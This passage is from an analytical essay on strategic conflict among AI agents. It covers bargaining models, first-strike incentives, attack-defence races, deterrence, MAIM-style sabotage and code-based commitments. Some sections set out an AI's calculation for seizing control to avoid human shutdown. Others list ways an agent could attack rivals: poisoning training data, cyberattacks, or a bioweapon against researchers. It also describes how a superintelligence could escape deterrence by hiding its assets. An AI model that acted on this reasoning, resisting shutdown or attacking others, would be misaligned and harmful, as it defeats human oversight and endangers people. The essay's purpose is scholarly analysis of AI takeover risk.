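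Eckersley did not think the computers of the time were secure enough. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015* (2015), he believed engineers would have to rebuild hardware from the ground up, although researchers disagreed about this. Processors leak information through their timing, power consumption and radio emissions. Many also contained smaller components designed in the 1980s and 1990s, which nobody had rigorously re-engineered to withstand modern attacks. He expected AIs to run on insecure machines unless this changed. The safer of the two possibilities therefore depends on work that, in his view, companies racing to build AI had little incentive to do.

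### Fear of a surprise attack

Even if a stable division exists, the agents may not trust each other to respect it. Thomas Schelling illustrated this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, the householder may think that the burglar thinks so, and either may fire to avoid being shot. A pre-emptive attack is one made because the attacker expects its rival to attack at any moment.

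The model shows how much suspicion it takes to cause such an attack. Suppose A and B are equally strong and each holds half the data centre. An agent that strikes first wins with probability 0.5 + a, so its victim wins with probability 0.5 − a. If both strike at once, each wins with probability 0.5. Fighting reduces each agent's payoff by c. A assigns probability q to B striking.

If A waits, it keeps its half unless B strikes, in which case A loses a + c on average. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 − q(a + c). If A strikes, it pays c for certain but gains a if B was waiting, so striking is worth 0.5 − c + (1 − q)a. Waiting is at least as good when

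q ≤ 1 − a/c.

With a = 0.05, so that the first-strike advantage pf − ps is 0.1, the threshold depends on the cost of a fight as follows:

| Cost of a fight to each agent | Highest chance of a strike by B at which A still waits |
|---|---|
| 200 servers (c = 0.2) | 75% |
| 100 servers (c = 0.1) | 50% |
| 60 servers (c = 0.06) | 17% |
| 50 servers (c = 0.05) | 0% |

If each side would lose 60 servers by fighting, an even split is stable by Fearon's condition, since the total loss of 0.12 exceeds the first-strike advantage of 0.1. Yet a one-in-five suspicion is enough to make A attack. Reducing the losses from fighting therefore lowers the amount of distrust that a division can survive well before it makes a stable division impossible.

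B's threshold is the same as A's, so each agent's fear of being attacked can increase the other's. Suppose each agent knows its own cost of fighting but not its rival's, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200 servers. Let a be 0.04. An agent whose cost is below 40 servers strikes whatever it expects its rival to do, so each knows there is at least a 20% chance that the other will attack. That makes an agent with a cost of 45 servers strike as well, which raises the chance further, and so on. The process soon stops, at a chance of about 28%. But if a small improvement in the technology of surprise attack raises a to 0.06, the process doesn't stop until both agents are certain to attack, even if the cost to each is in fact 200 servers.

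Schelling's problem involves a single decision, but digital agents might watch each other for years, so a chance of attack that is too small to matter on any one day can become important. Saklakov (2026) calculates this effect in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* for an AI that humans may shut down. The AI earns a fixed reward in each period and values a reward one period later at 99% of its present value. If humans shut it down with a probability of 1% in each period, its expected total reward is worth about 50 periods of present reward. If it seizes control, it takes a one-time loss but is safe from shutdown for ever, and its future reward is worth 99 periods. It therefore gains by seizing control if the loss is less than about 49 periods' reward.

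Saklakov also argues that if the AI would lose nothing from a confrontation, and both sides know it, no peaceful equilibrium is stable, because either the AI attacks or the humans shut it down before it can.

Saklakov has no theorem about several AIs, but a rival that might attack in any period would give an agent the same reason to act early that a human with an off-switch does. The size of the incentive depends heavily on the assumption that an attack always succeeds. If failure left the agent with nothing, it would need a slightly better than even chance of success to make attacking worthwhile, even if launching the attack took no resources. That could be enough to deter both agents if they were well matched.

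### A race between attack and defence

In a race to develop powerful AI, one agent may be able to attack before its rivals have built their defences. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this case in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem. They imagine power-seeking AGIs that can improve themselves appearing one after another. The outcome is unipolar if the first disables all the others and multipolar if several survive.

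In the simplest version there are two AGIs, a leader and a laggard. The leader prepares an attack as soon as it can, and the laggard prepares a defence as soon as it can. Attack time (AT) is how long the leader needs to plan and execute its attack, and defence time (DT) is how long the laggard needs to plan and execute its defence. Lag time (LT) is how far the laggard's development is behind the leader's. By definition, an attack permanently disempowers a rival that has not completed its defence. The leader therefore prevails if

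AT < LT + DT.

Suppose the leader needs 30 days to attack and the laggard needs 10 days to defend itself. If the laggard is 15 days behind, its defence is ready on day 25 and both survive. If it is 25 days behind, its defence is ready on day 35, five days too late. The time each AGI takes to develop before it can attack or defend doesn't affect the result, as long as it is the same for both.

The condition favours attack. A defender that can build defences just as fast as the leader builds attacks still loses, because it starts later. If the defender's lag is longer than the time the leader needs to build an attack, the defender loses however quickly it can build defences.

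In an illustration by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, someone who is confident that the lag will last months, and that attack and defence will each take days, might put the chance of a unipolar outcome at 92% or more. If the lag instead averages 15 days, attack time 30 and defence time 3, with an uncertainty of a few days in each, the chance falls to about 0.3%. Nobody has measured any of these durations, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that lag time and defence time may well both exceed attack time. If an attacker and a defender each have the resources to find one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, so the attack gets through, although the balance may shift towards defence as both invest more. Lags will be long if capabilities grow in unpredictable jumps, and shorter if many developers are close behind the leader.

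Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also let each AGI decide whether attacking is worthwhile. W is the value of attacking and winning, F is the value of attacking and failing, and P is the value of not attacking. The leader attacks if its chance of success is greater than (P − F)/(W − F). With W = 1, P = 0.5 and F = 0.3, that threshold is about 29%. If failure is less harmful, with F = 0.45, the threshold falls to about 9%. If a failed attack leaves the leader no worse off than peace, any chance of success is enough. They conclude that a potential attacker will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty, such as lost trade or retaliation.

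Doubt about who is ahead discourages attack in this model. A laggard that prepares an attack instead of a defence is helpless if the leader strikes first. Its own attack also has to overcome the lag, since it succeeds against a leader that is building defences only if AT + LT < DT. An AGI that doesn't know whether it is the leader must therefore expect a lower chance of success and a higher chance of being attacked, and both are reasons to defend. In the bargaining model, by contrast, doubt about a rival's strength is a cause of war. The paper's explanation is that information prevents war in the bargaining model by helping the two sides find a deal, whereas AGIs are assumed not to make deals, so doubt mostly makes them hesitate to attack.

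Adding more rivals also favours defence. An attacker seeking a unipolar outcome has to defeat all of them and divide its resources among the attacks. Even with a 90% chance against each of five rivals, it would defeat all five only 59% of the time if the attacks were independent. Each agent also faces more potential attackers, so it has more reason to build defences. A first strike that seems worthwhile between two superpowers may therefore be unwise when there are many rivals. This protection would weaken if the rivals all ran the same software, since an attacker could then use a single flaw to defeat them all.

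The most questionable assumption is the absence of deals. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend it by arguing that a laggard has no reason to make concessions, because the leader would still benefit from attacking afterwards. But certain victory doesn't by itself rule out a bargain. If the leader would lose 50 servers in an attack, it would do better to accept 960 of the 1,000 peacefully than to take them all by force. The deal fails because the leader's opportunity is temporary. Once the laggard has completed its defence, it has no reason to go on handing over 960 servers. The leader expects this, so it attacks while it still can. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that large gains from trade could give the leader a reason to keep an agreement, which would make a multipolar outcome more likely.

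The model also assumes that a completed defence stops all later attacks and that a successful attack disables the victim permanently. But new software brings new flaws, and a victim with hidden backups might return. If either assumption fails, winning the race would be worth less.

### Growth as a reason to attack early

The leader in the polarity model attacks because its advantage won't last, so its attack is preventive as well as early. Whether a shift in power causes war depends on how fast the shift is.

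In the earlier example, two evenly matched agents would each lose 0.1 by fighting. Now A is growing stronger, and a month's use of the data centre is worth 2% of owning it for good. If B fights today, it can expect 0.4. If it waits, the most A can give it for the month is the use of all 1,000 servers, worth 0.02. After that, A will offer B only what B could get by fighting then. B therefore waits only if 0.02 plus 98% of the value of fighting next month is at least 0.4. That holds if A's chance of winning rises from 50% to no more than about 51.2% during the month. If it rises more than that, B attacks now, even if A offers it every server for the month.

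At the fastest pace that avoids war, A would need just over two years to raise its odds from 50% to 90%. If fighting cost each agent only 0.01, A would need about 29 months for the same gain. The speed of the shift therefore matters far more here than the cost of fighting. An upgrade that improved A's odds by 10 points overnight would cause a war that no concession from A could prevent. Powell argues that large, rapid shifts in power are the common mechanism behind preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and conflicts over prizes that confer future strength. A first strike is such a shift, since it can suddenly leave the agent that waited with much worse odds.

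Simon Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI capabilities to grow quickly enough to matter. First, scaling laws, which describe how a model's accuracy improves with more data and computing power, have held over many orders of magnitude, and developers have a financial incentive to keep investing. Second, new capabilities can emerge suddenly, when a larger model succeeds at tasks that smaller ones could not do. Third, AI systems may improve AI systems, so that each gain speeds up the next.

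Goldstein worries most about sudden jumps in power. He cites a later result of Fearon's that rational agents may be able to prevent war reliably by bargaining if power shifts continuously. He also draws on the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that leaders treat the speed of a rival's rise as a sign of how far it will eventually overtake them. A fast rise also leaves the declining side less time to arm, find allies or seek an accommodation. Goldstein gives Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as one example of a strike meant to prevent a future power shift. The rising side may anticipate such a strike and attack first, so a power shift gives both sides a motive to attack.

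Some of these points apply less well to two AIs than to AIs and humans. Fast growth gives an AI a preventive motive only if the growth is uneven, because the odds of winning depend on relative strength. If A and B both become ten times as capable over the same year, neither has a new reason to attack. Humans facing AI can expect to fall behind because their abilities improve so slowly, but a digital agent may be able to keep up by copying its rival's advances or buying the same hardware.

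Capabilities could well grow unevenly, though. If AI systems speed up their own development, an agent with a small lead may pull further ahead, and a sudden new capability will probably appear in one agent before the other. Even when both expect to be equally strong in the long run, the first to get an upgrade has a temporary advantage, which its rival can foresee. If A's upgrade is due on Monday and B's on Friday, B has a motive to strike preventively on Sunday, and A has one on Thursday.

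Some of Goldstein's other arguments depend on differences between humans and machines. For example, he expects humans to be overconfident because many will assume that AIs can never be more than docile tools. Two AIs have no obvious reason to make that mistake about each other. But his point that humans and AIs have no record of past wars from which to judge the odds also applies to two new kinds of digital agent.

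Goldstein also argues that a war between AIs and humans would be hard to limit. States often keep wars limited by observing conspicuous boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons, which Schelling called focal points. Goldstein models the choice between limited and total war as a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side fights a total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. As with the surprise attack, restraint is the better choice only if the chance that the other side will abandon it is below one half. AIs may have no cities or civilians, so humans and AIs may lack limits that both would recognise.

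Two digital agents would be more alike. Both have backups, for instance, and each might expect the other to see that leaving backups alone is a natural limit on the fighting. But states have had centuries to establish such conventions, while two new agents might have to rely on one in their first fight.

Disputes over growth seem to arise just as strongly between digital agents. Goldstein suggests that humans and AIs might clash over whether AIs have a right to improve themselves, and that there is no obvious compromise, because allowing limited improvement means allowing a limited shift in power. A would face the same difficulty in negotiating with B. It could offer B more servers in return for a halt to B's research, but the servers would also make B stronger. Goldstein's example of an off-switch raises a similar problem. If A insisted on being able to shut B's servers down remotely, B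 would be safer only until A decided to do so.

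## The view that defence and retaliation keep the peace

An agent that could strike first may still hold back if it expects the strike to fail, or expects to lose more than it gains. Writers on deterrence call the first case denial and the second punishment. *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's analysis of a plan for deterrence between states, gives examples of both. Arming an ally against invasion is denial, because it makes the invasion less likely to succeed. Threatening economic sanctions is punishment, because the invader would be worse off even if the invasion succeeded. Strategists often consider credible denial more stable than punishment. If digital agents could rely on either, several of them might coexist for a long time, even if some wanted to take everything.

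### What one agent would need to overwhelm the others

An agent that wants to dominate its rivals needs a large lead and must turn it into power before they catch up. Self-improvement might enlarge a small lead, but how much depends on how long each round takes. Suppose A is six months ahead of B and both double their capabilities at the same pace. A is 64 times as capable as B if each doubling takes one month, but only twice as capable if it takes six. Training a new frontier model commonly seems to take three to six months, so a leader that improves itself by training successors would complete only one or two rounds before a close rival began to do the same.

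The returns might also diminish. If capability grows by a fixed amount each month, a leader in its twelfth month is twice as capable as a rival in its sixth, but a year later it is only a third more capable. New chips and power stations take months or years to build, however capable the agent that orders them. But an agent might improve faster by learning new skills while it runs, as people do, or by rewriting the software around its model without retraining the model.

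Even with a large lead, A would need a method of attack that works quickly. Buying up the world's computing power or gaining political influence would probably take longer than a few months. A could poison its rivals' training data, publish fake research to mislead them, or use a biological weapon against the people who work on them. But the most obvious method is a cyberattack on the machines that train or run its rivals. A could delete every copy of B that it finds, or degrade B by adding small errors to its code without anyone discovering why.

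The case for coexistence depends heavily on how well agents can defend their software. Its proponents tend to think that defence generally has the advantage online, especially once defenders have AI security engineers. In a close race, those engineers would be almost as good as the attacker's. The argument is much weaker if the attacker is already a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), since it would probably be very good at cyberattack.

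An agent that never wins a decisive battle might still outgrow its rivals, because the more servers it has, the more money it earns to buy others. In strategy games such as *Civilization*, a player who gets ahead of the computer-controlled empires usually keeps growing until they win. When several humans play, the weaker players tend to foresee this and form an alliance against the leader. European states formed similar alliances in the 17th and 18th centuries.

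Suppose A is 1.5 times as strong as each of four rivals, and allies can add their strengths. A could beat any one of them, but the four combined outmatch it by 4 to 1.5. If all five grow at the same rate, the alliance can restrain A indefinitely. If A doubles its strength every six months and the others double theirs every twelve, A overtakes all four combined after about 17 months. The alliance has to act before then, but each member would prefer the others to do the fighting, and A can offer any of them a good deal to stay out.

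In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that humans would probably be safer with several superintelligences than with one, because a single one is more likely to disempower humanity. But defences strong enough to stop a hostile AI from eliminating its rivals would also stop a friendly AI from eliminating hostile ones.

### The attacker's dilemma

Security specialists often speak of a defender's dilemma, in which the defender must block every attack while the attacker needs to succeed only once. After its bomb in Brighton failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984, the IRA said that it had to be lucky only once, but its targets had to be lucky always.

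Richard Bejtlich, who writes on network security, argued the reverse in 2009, saying that an intruder has to stay hidden throughout an attack because the defender needs to notice only one sign of it. David Bianco, another security specialist, calls this the attacker's dilemma. If an attack takes 20 steps and the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each one, the attacker has only a 36% chance of finishing unseen.

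Which dilemma matters more depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success. If failure has no consequences, an attacker that tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But if each attempt also has a 5% chance of exposing the attacker and ending its campaign, its chance of ever succeeding is one in six.

Larger attacks are usually easier to notice, and any of the people involved may reveal them, as Edward Snowden did with American surveillance. An agent whose copies all share one aim might face a lower risk of leaks, although Hanson's doubts about the loyalty of large groups of copies apply here too.

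Cryptographers have made this kind of deterrence precise. *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, by Aumann and Lindell, considers parties that distrust each other but want to compute something together, such as the result of an auction, without revealing their private inputs. Earlier work mostly assumed either a cheat that follows the rules but tries to learn what it can, or one that will do anything. Protocols that withstood the second kind were rarely efficient enough to use. Aumann and Lindell therefore introduce a covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but doesn't want to get caught. They think this describes many companies, politicians and diplomats.

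Their protocols have at least a probability ε, which they call the deterrence factor, of catching any attempt to cheat. In the basic version, one party prepares two scrambled copies of the computation, and the other opens one at random to check it. A party that has tampered with one copy has an even chance of getting caught, so ε is 1/2. Preparing ten copies raises it to 9/10. In its most efficient form, the basic protocol takes only about twice the work of one that assumes everybody follows the rules.

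Aumann and Lindell had to tie the guarantee to how often a party cheats. A party that cheats 1% of the time can't get caught more than 1% of the time, so they couldn't guarantee a fixed 50% chance of catching it. A party can still cheat without being caught, and may then learn the others' secrets. The risk of getting caught protects the others by deterring cheating, but only if a party has enough to lose from being caught.

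How costly it must be follows from a short calculation. Let G be what A gains from an attack that B doesn't detect, L what A loses if B catches it, and q the chance that B does. On average, the attack is worth (1 − q)G − qL to A. A holds back if this is no more than zero, which means

q ≥ G/(G + L).

If A would gain 1 from an undetected attack and lose 4 from a detected one, a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If backups cut A's loss to 0.25, B has to detect 80% of attacks.

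This assumes that A gets nothing from an attack that B detects. If A keeps its gain anyway, perhaps because it has already copied a secret, the attack is worth G − qL and the threshold rises to G/L. The table compares the two cases for a gain of 1.

| Loss if caught | Detection needed if A forfeits the gain | Detection needed if A keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 25% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% |
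| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 80% | No chance of detection is enough |

In the bottom right-hand case, A would attack in full view.

A acts on its own estimate of q, which may be wrong. If the threshold is 20% and B detects half of all attacks, A will still attack when it believes B detects only 10%. B could correct the mistake by describing its sensors, but that would help A avoid them. B might do better to reveal only that it has sensors, so that A has to guess what they can detect.

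A superintelligence could escape this deterrent by moving its assets out of reach, for example by building factories underground or in space. Its rivals would then have more trouble watching it, which lowers q, and the factories would survive retaliation, which lowers L. An agent that cared about little except itself and its backups might then attack as soon as it had a weapon that its rivals hadn't foreseen. Deterrence among agents of roughly human ability might therefore last only until one of them became a superintelligence, unless they agreed to prevent that.

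The objection is most convincing once the agent has moved its assets. Until then, rivals may notice the construction and have time to respond, but noticing it also gives them a reason to attack before the move is complete.

### Peace when nobody can block an attack

Nuclear weapons suggest that peace does not require strong defences. Interceptors are a very inefficient defence against missiles, and an attacker could avoid them by hiding a bomb in a shipping container. The United States has far stronger conventional forces than North Korea and might win a nuclear war against it. But it can't simply impose its will, because North Korea's retaliation would destroy too much of what Americans value.

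Retaliation could protect digital agents in the same way. In the earlier model of first strikes, an advantage of 0.2 for whoever attacked first ruled out every stable division if each agent would lose 50 servers by fighting, but not if each would lose 150. An agent that could destroy another 100 of its attacker's servers after a surprise attack would raise the attacker's loss from 50 to 150. Even a weaker agent could deter an attack if it could destroy enough servers that winning would not be worth the losses.

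The threat of retaliation could also protect others. Suppose agent A wants to take resources that some humans depend on, and agent B cares about those humans at least a little. If B has a weapon that A can't block, and commits to using it in their defence, A may leave them alone even if A's economy is much larger than B's.

This kind of peace is harder to keep when many agents have such weapons, because some may attack whatever the consequences, out of spite, fanaticism or error. If each agent has a 1% chance of doing so in any year, the chance of at least one attack is about 2% a year with two agents and 63% with a hundred. Additional rivals make conquest harder, but they also make an attack that the threat of retaliation cannot deter more likely. *Deterrence Among Three to Twelve Nuclear Powers* (Cioffi-Revilla, 2024) describes nuclear deterrence as fundamentally unstable even between two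 powers, with the weapons each side maintains only partly offsetting this instability.

One proposed answer is that the first powers to develop unblockable weapons should stop everyone else from getting them. That would leave few enough armed agents for retaliation to work, but everyone else would depend on those agents' goodwill.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

States could also try to deter each other from building a dominant AI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in 2025 under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence would sabotage the project before it succeeded. It could begin with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres, and finally threaten wider hostilities. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks and his co-authors also recommend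 building data centres far from cities, so that a strike on one would kill fewer people.

The name MAIM refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which each side could answer a nuclear attack with a devastating counterattack. But AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that MAIM relies mainly on preventive sabotage, while nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, adds that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line because a nuclear attack is unmistakable.

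A red line for AI research is much harder to draw. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, which he thinks would take months to produce a superintelligence. MIRI objects that this might happen too quickly for a rival to respond. A state could also approach the line in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Inspections might help, and a state could try to obtain them by threatening sabotage. But the threat is credible only if the state can tell when its rival has crossed the line, and it may need the inspections to do that.

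Poor observation could cause attacks as well as fail to prevent them. AI Frontiers describes a scenario in which the United States sees China stockpile chips for a nationwide cloud service and mistakes this for a bid for superintelligence. A country could also miss a real bid, because progress can come from better algorithms that don't require more chips. In January 2025, American officials and AI developers said they were surprised by R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had built with far fewer resources than American rivals used.

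Even good monitoring would produce mostly false alarms if real bids for superintelligence were rare. Suppose a real bid is under way in one month out of a hundred, and monitors detect 90% of real bids but also raise the alarm in 5% of the months without one. About 85% of alarms would then be false. A state that knows its rival faces the same uncertainty may attack first because it fears that the rival will attack by mistake, much like the householder and burglar in Schelling's example.

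Sabotage may also achieve too little. Developers can restore the last version of a model saved before the interference. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. Covert sabotage might persuade a rival that its project was hopeless, but a rival that expected sabotage would blame the sabotage for its failures. MIRI concludes that deterring a state that hopes for world dominance would probably require threatening much broader punishment, with a greater risk of war.

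AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends MAIM against a different complaint. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". The article replies that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that threatening to sabotage it is self-defence. This defends the threat's legitimacy, but a state would still need to know when to carry it out.

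A digital agent, A, would face some of the same difficulties if it tried to stop another agent, B, from improving itself. A might respond within seconds and watch B more closely than one state can watch another, but B would keep backups of its work. If A destroyed a week of progress each month, B would still advance at about three-quarters of its normal speed.

### Surviving an attack and finding the attacker

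An agent can retaliate after an attack only if it has surviving copies that can still act, which depends on how many the attacker can find and destroy at once. Henry Kissinger described deterrence as a combination of power, the willingness to use it, and the potential attacker's belief in both. The agent must therefore also be willing to retaliate, but once it has lost its servers, it may gain nothing by doing so. It could leave the decision to an automatic system, but such a system might also respond to a false alarm.

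The survivors also have to know whom to punish. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) models a defender that faces several possible attackers and wants to retaliate only against the guilty one, but has uncertain evidence of which one struck.

Suppose B has three rivals, A, C and D, which attack equally often and leave no distinguishing traces. After any attack, B assigns each a one-in-three chance of being guilty. If C begins to attack four times as often, the chance that C is guilty rises to two-thirds, and the chance for A and D falls to one-sixth each. A and D can now attack with less fear of retaliation. Baliga and colleagues find that, as a result, when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others do too.

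If B needs allies to punish an attacker, it also has to convince them that it has identified the right attacker. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends Aumann and Lindell's protocols so that a party that catches a cheat receives a certificate, which it can publish to persuade others without revealing its private inputs. Nobody can forge a certificate to frame an innocent party. This could make it much easier for a coalition to act together, but only against cheating within a protocol designed to produce certificates. It wouldn't help against an agent that breaks into B's servers through an undisclosed flaw, because that agent isn't taking part in any such protocol.

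B can sometimes retaliate without knowing who attacked it, because an attacker that uses force to obtain a concession reveals something that it wants. For example, if an unknown agent disables B's servers and demands that B stop buying computing time in Iceland, B can threaten to disrupt the Icelandic data centres. An attacker that takes what it wants without making demands gives B less information to use in retaliating.

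### What two digital agents could threaten

Retaliation also has to threaten something the attacker values. Simon Goldstein doubts that humans would find such a target in a war with AIs. He draws on Schelling's observation that a limit on war is easier to maintain if each side can answer a violation in kind. In 1962 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed aiming at an enemy's military forces and sparing its civilians. Because both sides had cities to lose, this would give the enemy the strongest possible reason to spare American cities.

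If AIs have no cities, territory or civilians, humans can offer them nothing equivalent in return for sparing human civilians, and have no AI civilians to threaten. Humans might also be unable to attack the AIs' computers without killing many people, because some data centres may be in cities.

Goldstein suggests creating the missing symmetry. In 1955 the physicist Leo Szilard proposed that states publish price lists for attacks. Goldstein's version would match each human city with a cluster of AI computers, to show the AIs what they would lose by attacking that city. He also suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that a war could be fought over its borders.

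Two digital agents could match retaliation to an attack more easily. If A deletes 50 of B's instances, B can delete 50 of A's, and a price list could compare the value of different servers. Goldstein's point about distance also applies more fully to them. Distance gives states on different continents some protection because an army weakens as it moves away from home, but an attack over a network loses little strength over distance. Two digital agents would be just as exposed when far apart, unless they kept some of their machines disconnected.

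But an equal exchange deters neither agent if both can restore the deleted instances from backups. B has to threaten something that A can't easily replace. What that is depends on A's preferences, as does how much A loses when a copy is deleted. If A wants one particular instance to go on running, a threat to that instance is a strong deterrent. If A serves a cause, as Armstrong's paperclip agent does, B can threaten its factories and its stock of paperclips. Agents with the same hardware can therefore have very different amounts to lose. An agent that cares only about one running instance could be deterred by a rival that has spread its lineage across a thousand sites and has little to fear in return.

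Hidden backups also can't protect the servers A hopes to capture. If B can wreck 400 of its 500 servers after A takes them, A is left with only 100, and B can carry out this threat without knowing who took them. But the threat won't deter an agent that wants to destroy B and has no use for its servers.

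## The view that digital agents can settle even when attack is cheap

Agents can prevent attacks by making deals as well as threats, and digital agents may have ways of making deals that states lack. A digital agent could give a rival something close to a working copy of itself to question at length, which no government can do with its cabinet. It could also show the rival the code that will decide whether it keeps a promise.

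The argument that digital agents can settle starts from Fearon's finding that different aims do not by themselves lead to war. Even if agent A wants to use the servers to design paperclips and agent B wants to use them to prove theorems, both would prefer some ways of dividing the servers to a fight.

Fearon's argument implies that a deal is possible, but the deal need not be fair. If A would win 99 fights in 100 and each agent would lose 10 servers, B can expect nothing from a fight, so the bargaining range includes even a division that leaves B with nothing. The argument also assumes that A can offer B a choice between a deal and a fight. If A plans to corrupt B's code in secret, it can't demand concessions in exchange for holding back without revealing the plan.

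### Promises written in code

With a first-strike advantage of 0.2 and losses of 50 servers each, the two agents have no stable division. If both respect an even split, each keeps 500 servers. If A strikes while B waits, A can expect 550 and B 350. If both strike, each can expect 450. Whatever B does, A gets more by striking, and the same is true for B. They are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where both strike and expect 450 servers each, although they could have kept 500.

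A one-sided promise doesn't help, as *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out, because if A binds itself to wait, B strikes. But a promise can work if it depends on the other side's promise. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces this idea back at least to Schelling in 1956. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz applied it to programs that can read each other's code. Suppose each agent submits a program to act for it, and that program strikes unless the other agent's program is identical. Each agent then keeps 500 servers. If A submits any other program, B's program strikes, and A can expect at most 450.

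This program would treat a rival with one extra space in its code as an enemy. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more tolerant version in 2019. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. The other program may be simulating it in turn, but each level of simulation has a chance ε of ending the chain. If ε is 5%, the chain ends after 20 levels on average.

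A promise written into a program holds only while that program remains in control. Clifton describes a more thorough solution, a "value handshake", in which the two agents build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. If both hand all their servers to the successor, neither has to worry that the other will grow stronger and break the treaty.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an AGI might also change its own goals to bargain and make promises more effectively. Other agents would have to be able to observe those goals, at least in part. The same technique would make threats more effective, so it could also be used for blackmail.

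### Disclosure on condition

Binding promises don't help A if it can't tell how strong B is. Sometimes B's ability to prove its strength is enough to solve this. If B can do so without giving anything up, the strongest kind of B has a reason to. A can then infer from silence that B is not the strongest kind, so the next strongest also has a reason to prove its strength, and so on until only the weakest stays silent. Economists call this unravelling.

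Unravelling can fail when disclosure is costly. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), which models managers who report to investors, finds that full disclosure can be an equilibrium only if the cost of disclosing never exceeds the value of what a manager discloses. Unravelling can also fail when an agent gains nothing from being fully known. If A knows exactly how strong B is, A can offer B only what a fight would be worth to B and keep everything saved by not fighting. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies situations of this kind and finds that the ability to disclose can leave an agent worse off than having no evidence to show.

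DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) propose a remedy in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* and illustrate it with two countries on the verge of war. In the data centre example, suppose B has a 60% chance of winning a fight if it is strong and a 40% chance if it is weak, and each agent would lose 10 servers by fighting, whoever wins. A makes a single offer. B will accept no fewer than 590 servers if it is strong, but as few as 390 if it is weak.

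An earlier version of the paper, by DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, works out when A will gamble on the low offer. It does so if its estimate of the chance that B is strong is less than

(pS − pW)/(pS − pW + cA + cB),

where pS and pW are a strong and a weak B's chances of winning. Here the threshold is 0.2/0.22, or about 91%. If a fight cost each agent 100 servers, it would be 50%. When fighting is cheap, A therefore gambles unless it is nearly certain that B is strong.

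A strong B wants to prove its strength, but one of its two programs has a flaw. A doesn't know which one, and it would lose more by attacking the wrong program than it could gain by attacking the right one, so it doesn't guess. But an inspection that shows B's strength also shows where the flaw is. Suppose B would lose 100 servers in an attack through the flaw. If B fights, it can expect to end up with 590 servers. If it allows the inspection, A offers it 590 and then exploits the flaw, leaving B with 490, so a strong B refuses the inspection and fights.

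B does better to disclose conditionally. It shows A everything if and only if A has already bound itself not to exploit the flaw and to give B 600 servers if B proves strong or 400 if B proves weak. A strong B then gets 600 servers instead of the 590 it could expect from war, and A gets 400 instead of 390.

The general result works as follows.

1. The agents choose a target, which is a division for every combination of facts that they might disclose.
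2. Each submits a device, meaning a binding rule that reads the other's device and then determines what the agent discloses and what it does.
3. If both have submitted the agreed devices, they disclose everything to each other and carry out the target.
4. If one has submitted a different device, the other tells it nothing and punishes it by whatever action leaves it worst off.

An agent has no reason to submit a different device if, whatever private information it has, the target gives it at least as much on average as it could get under punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that every achievable target that meets this condition for both agents can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither agent gains if only it changes its device, and some of these targets waste nothing. The punisher has to keep its own private information hidden, because a rival that knew it might find a better response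 to the punishment.

The proof holds even for dishonest agents, because nobody can fake a disclosure. The economist Françoise Forges had proved a similar theorem in 2013 for agents that could make binding commitments but couldn't verify each other's secrets. Under her assumptions, the 600–400 deal fails because a weak B would claim to be strong.

If A thinks B has a one-in-five chance of being strong, the deal in the example is worth 560 servers to A on average, less than the 566 its original gamble was worth. A accepts only because B's device would otherwise punish it by fighting, even if B is weak. A deal that gave B 591 servers if strong or 391 if weak, one more than it could expect from a fight, would be worth 569 to A and would need no such threat.

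The theorem makes strong assumptions. The agents must be able to make binding commitments and prove what their secrets are, agree on how likely each possible secret is, and have access to a shared random signal. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither AI systems nor human institutions had the necessary transparency and powers of commitment when they wrote. The theorem also shows only that a peaceful equilibrium exists, not that the agents will find it or which of the many possible targets they will choose.

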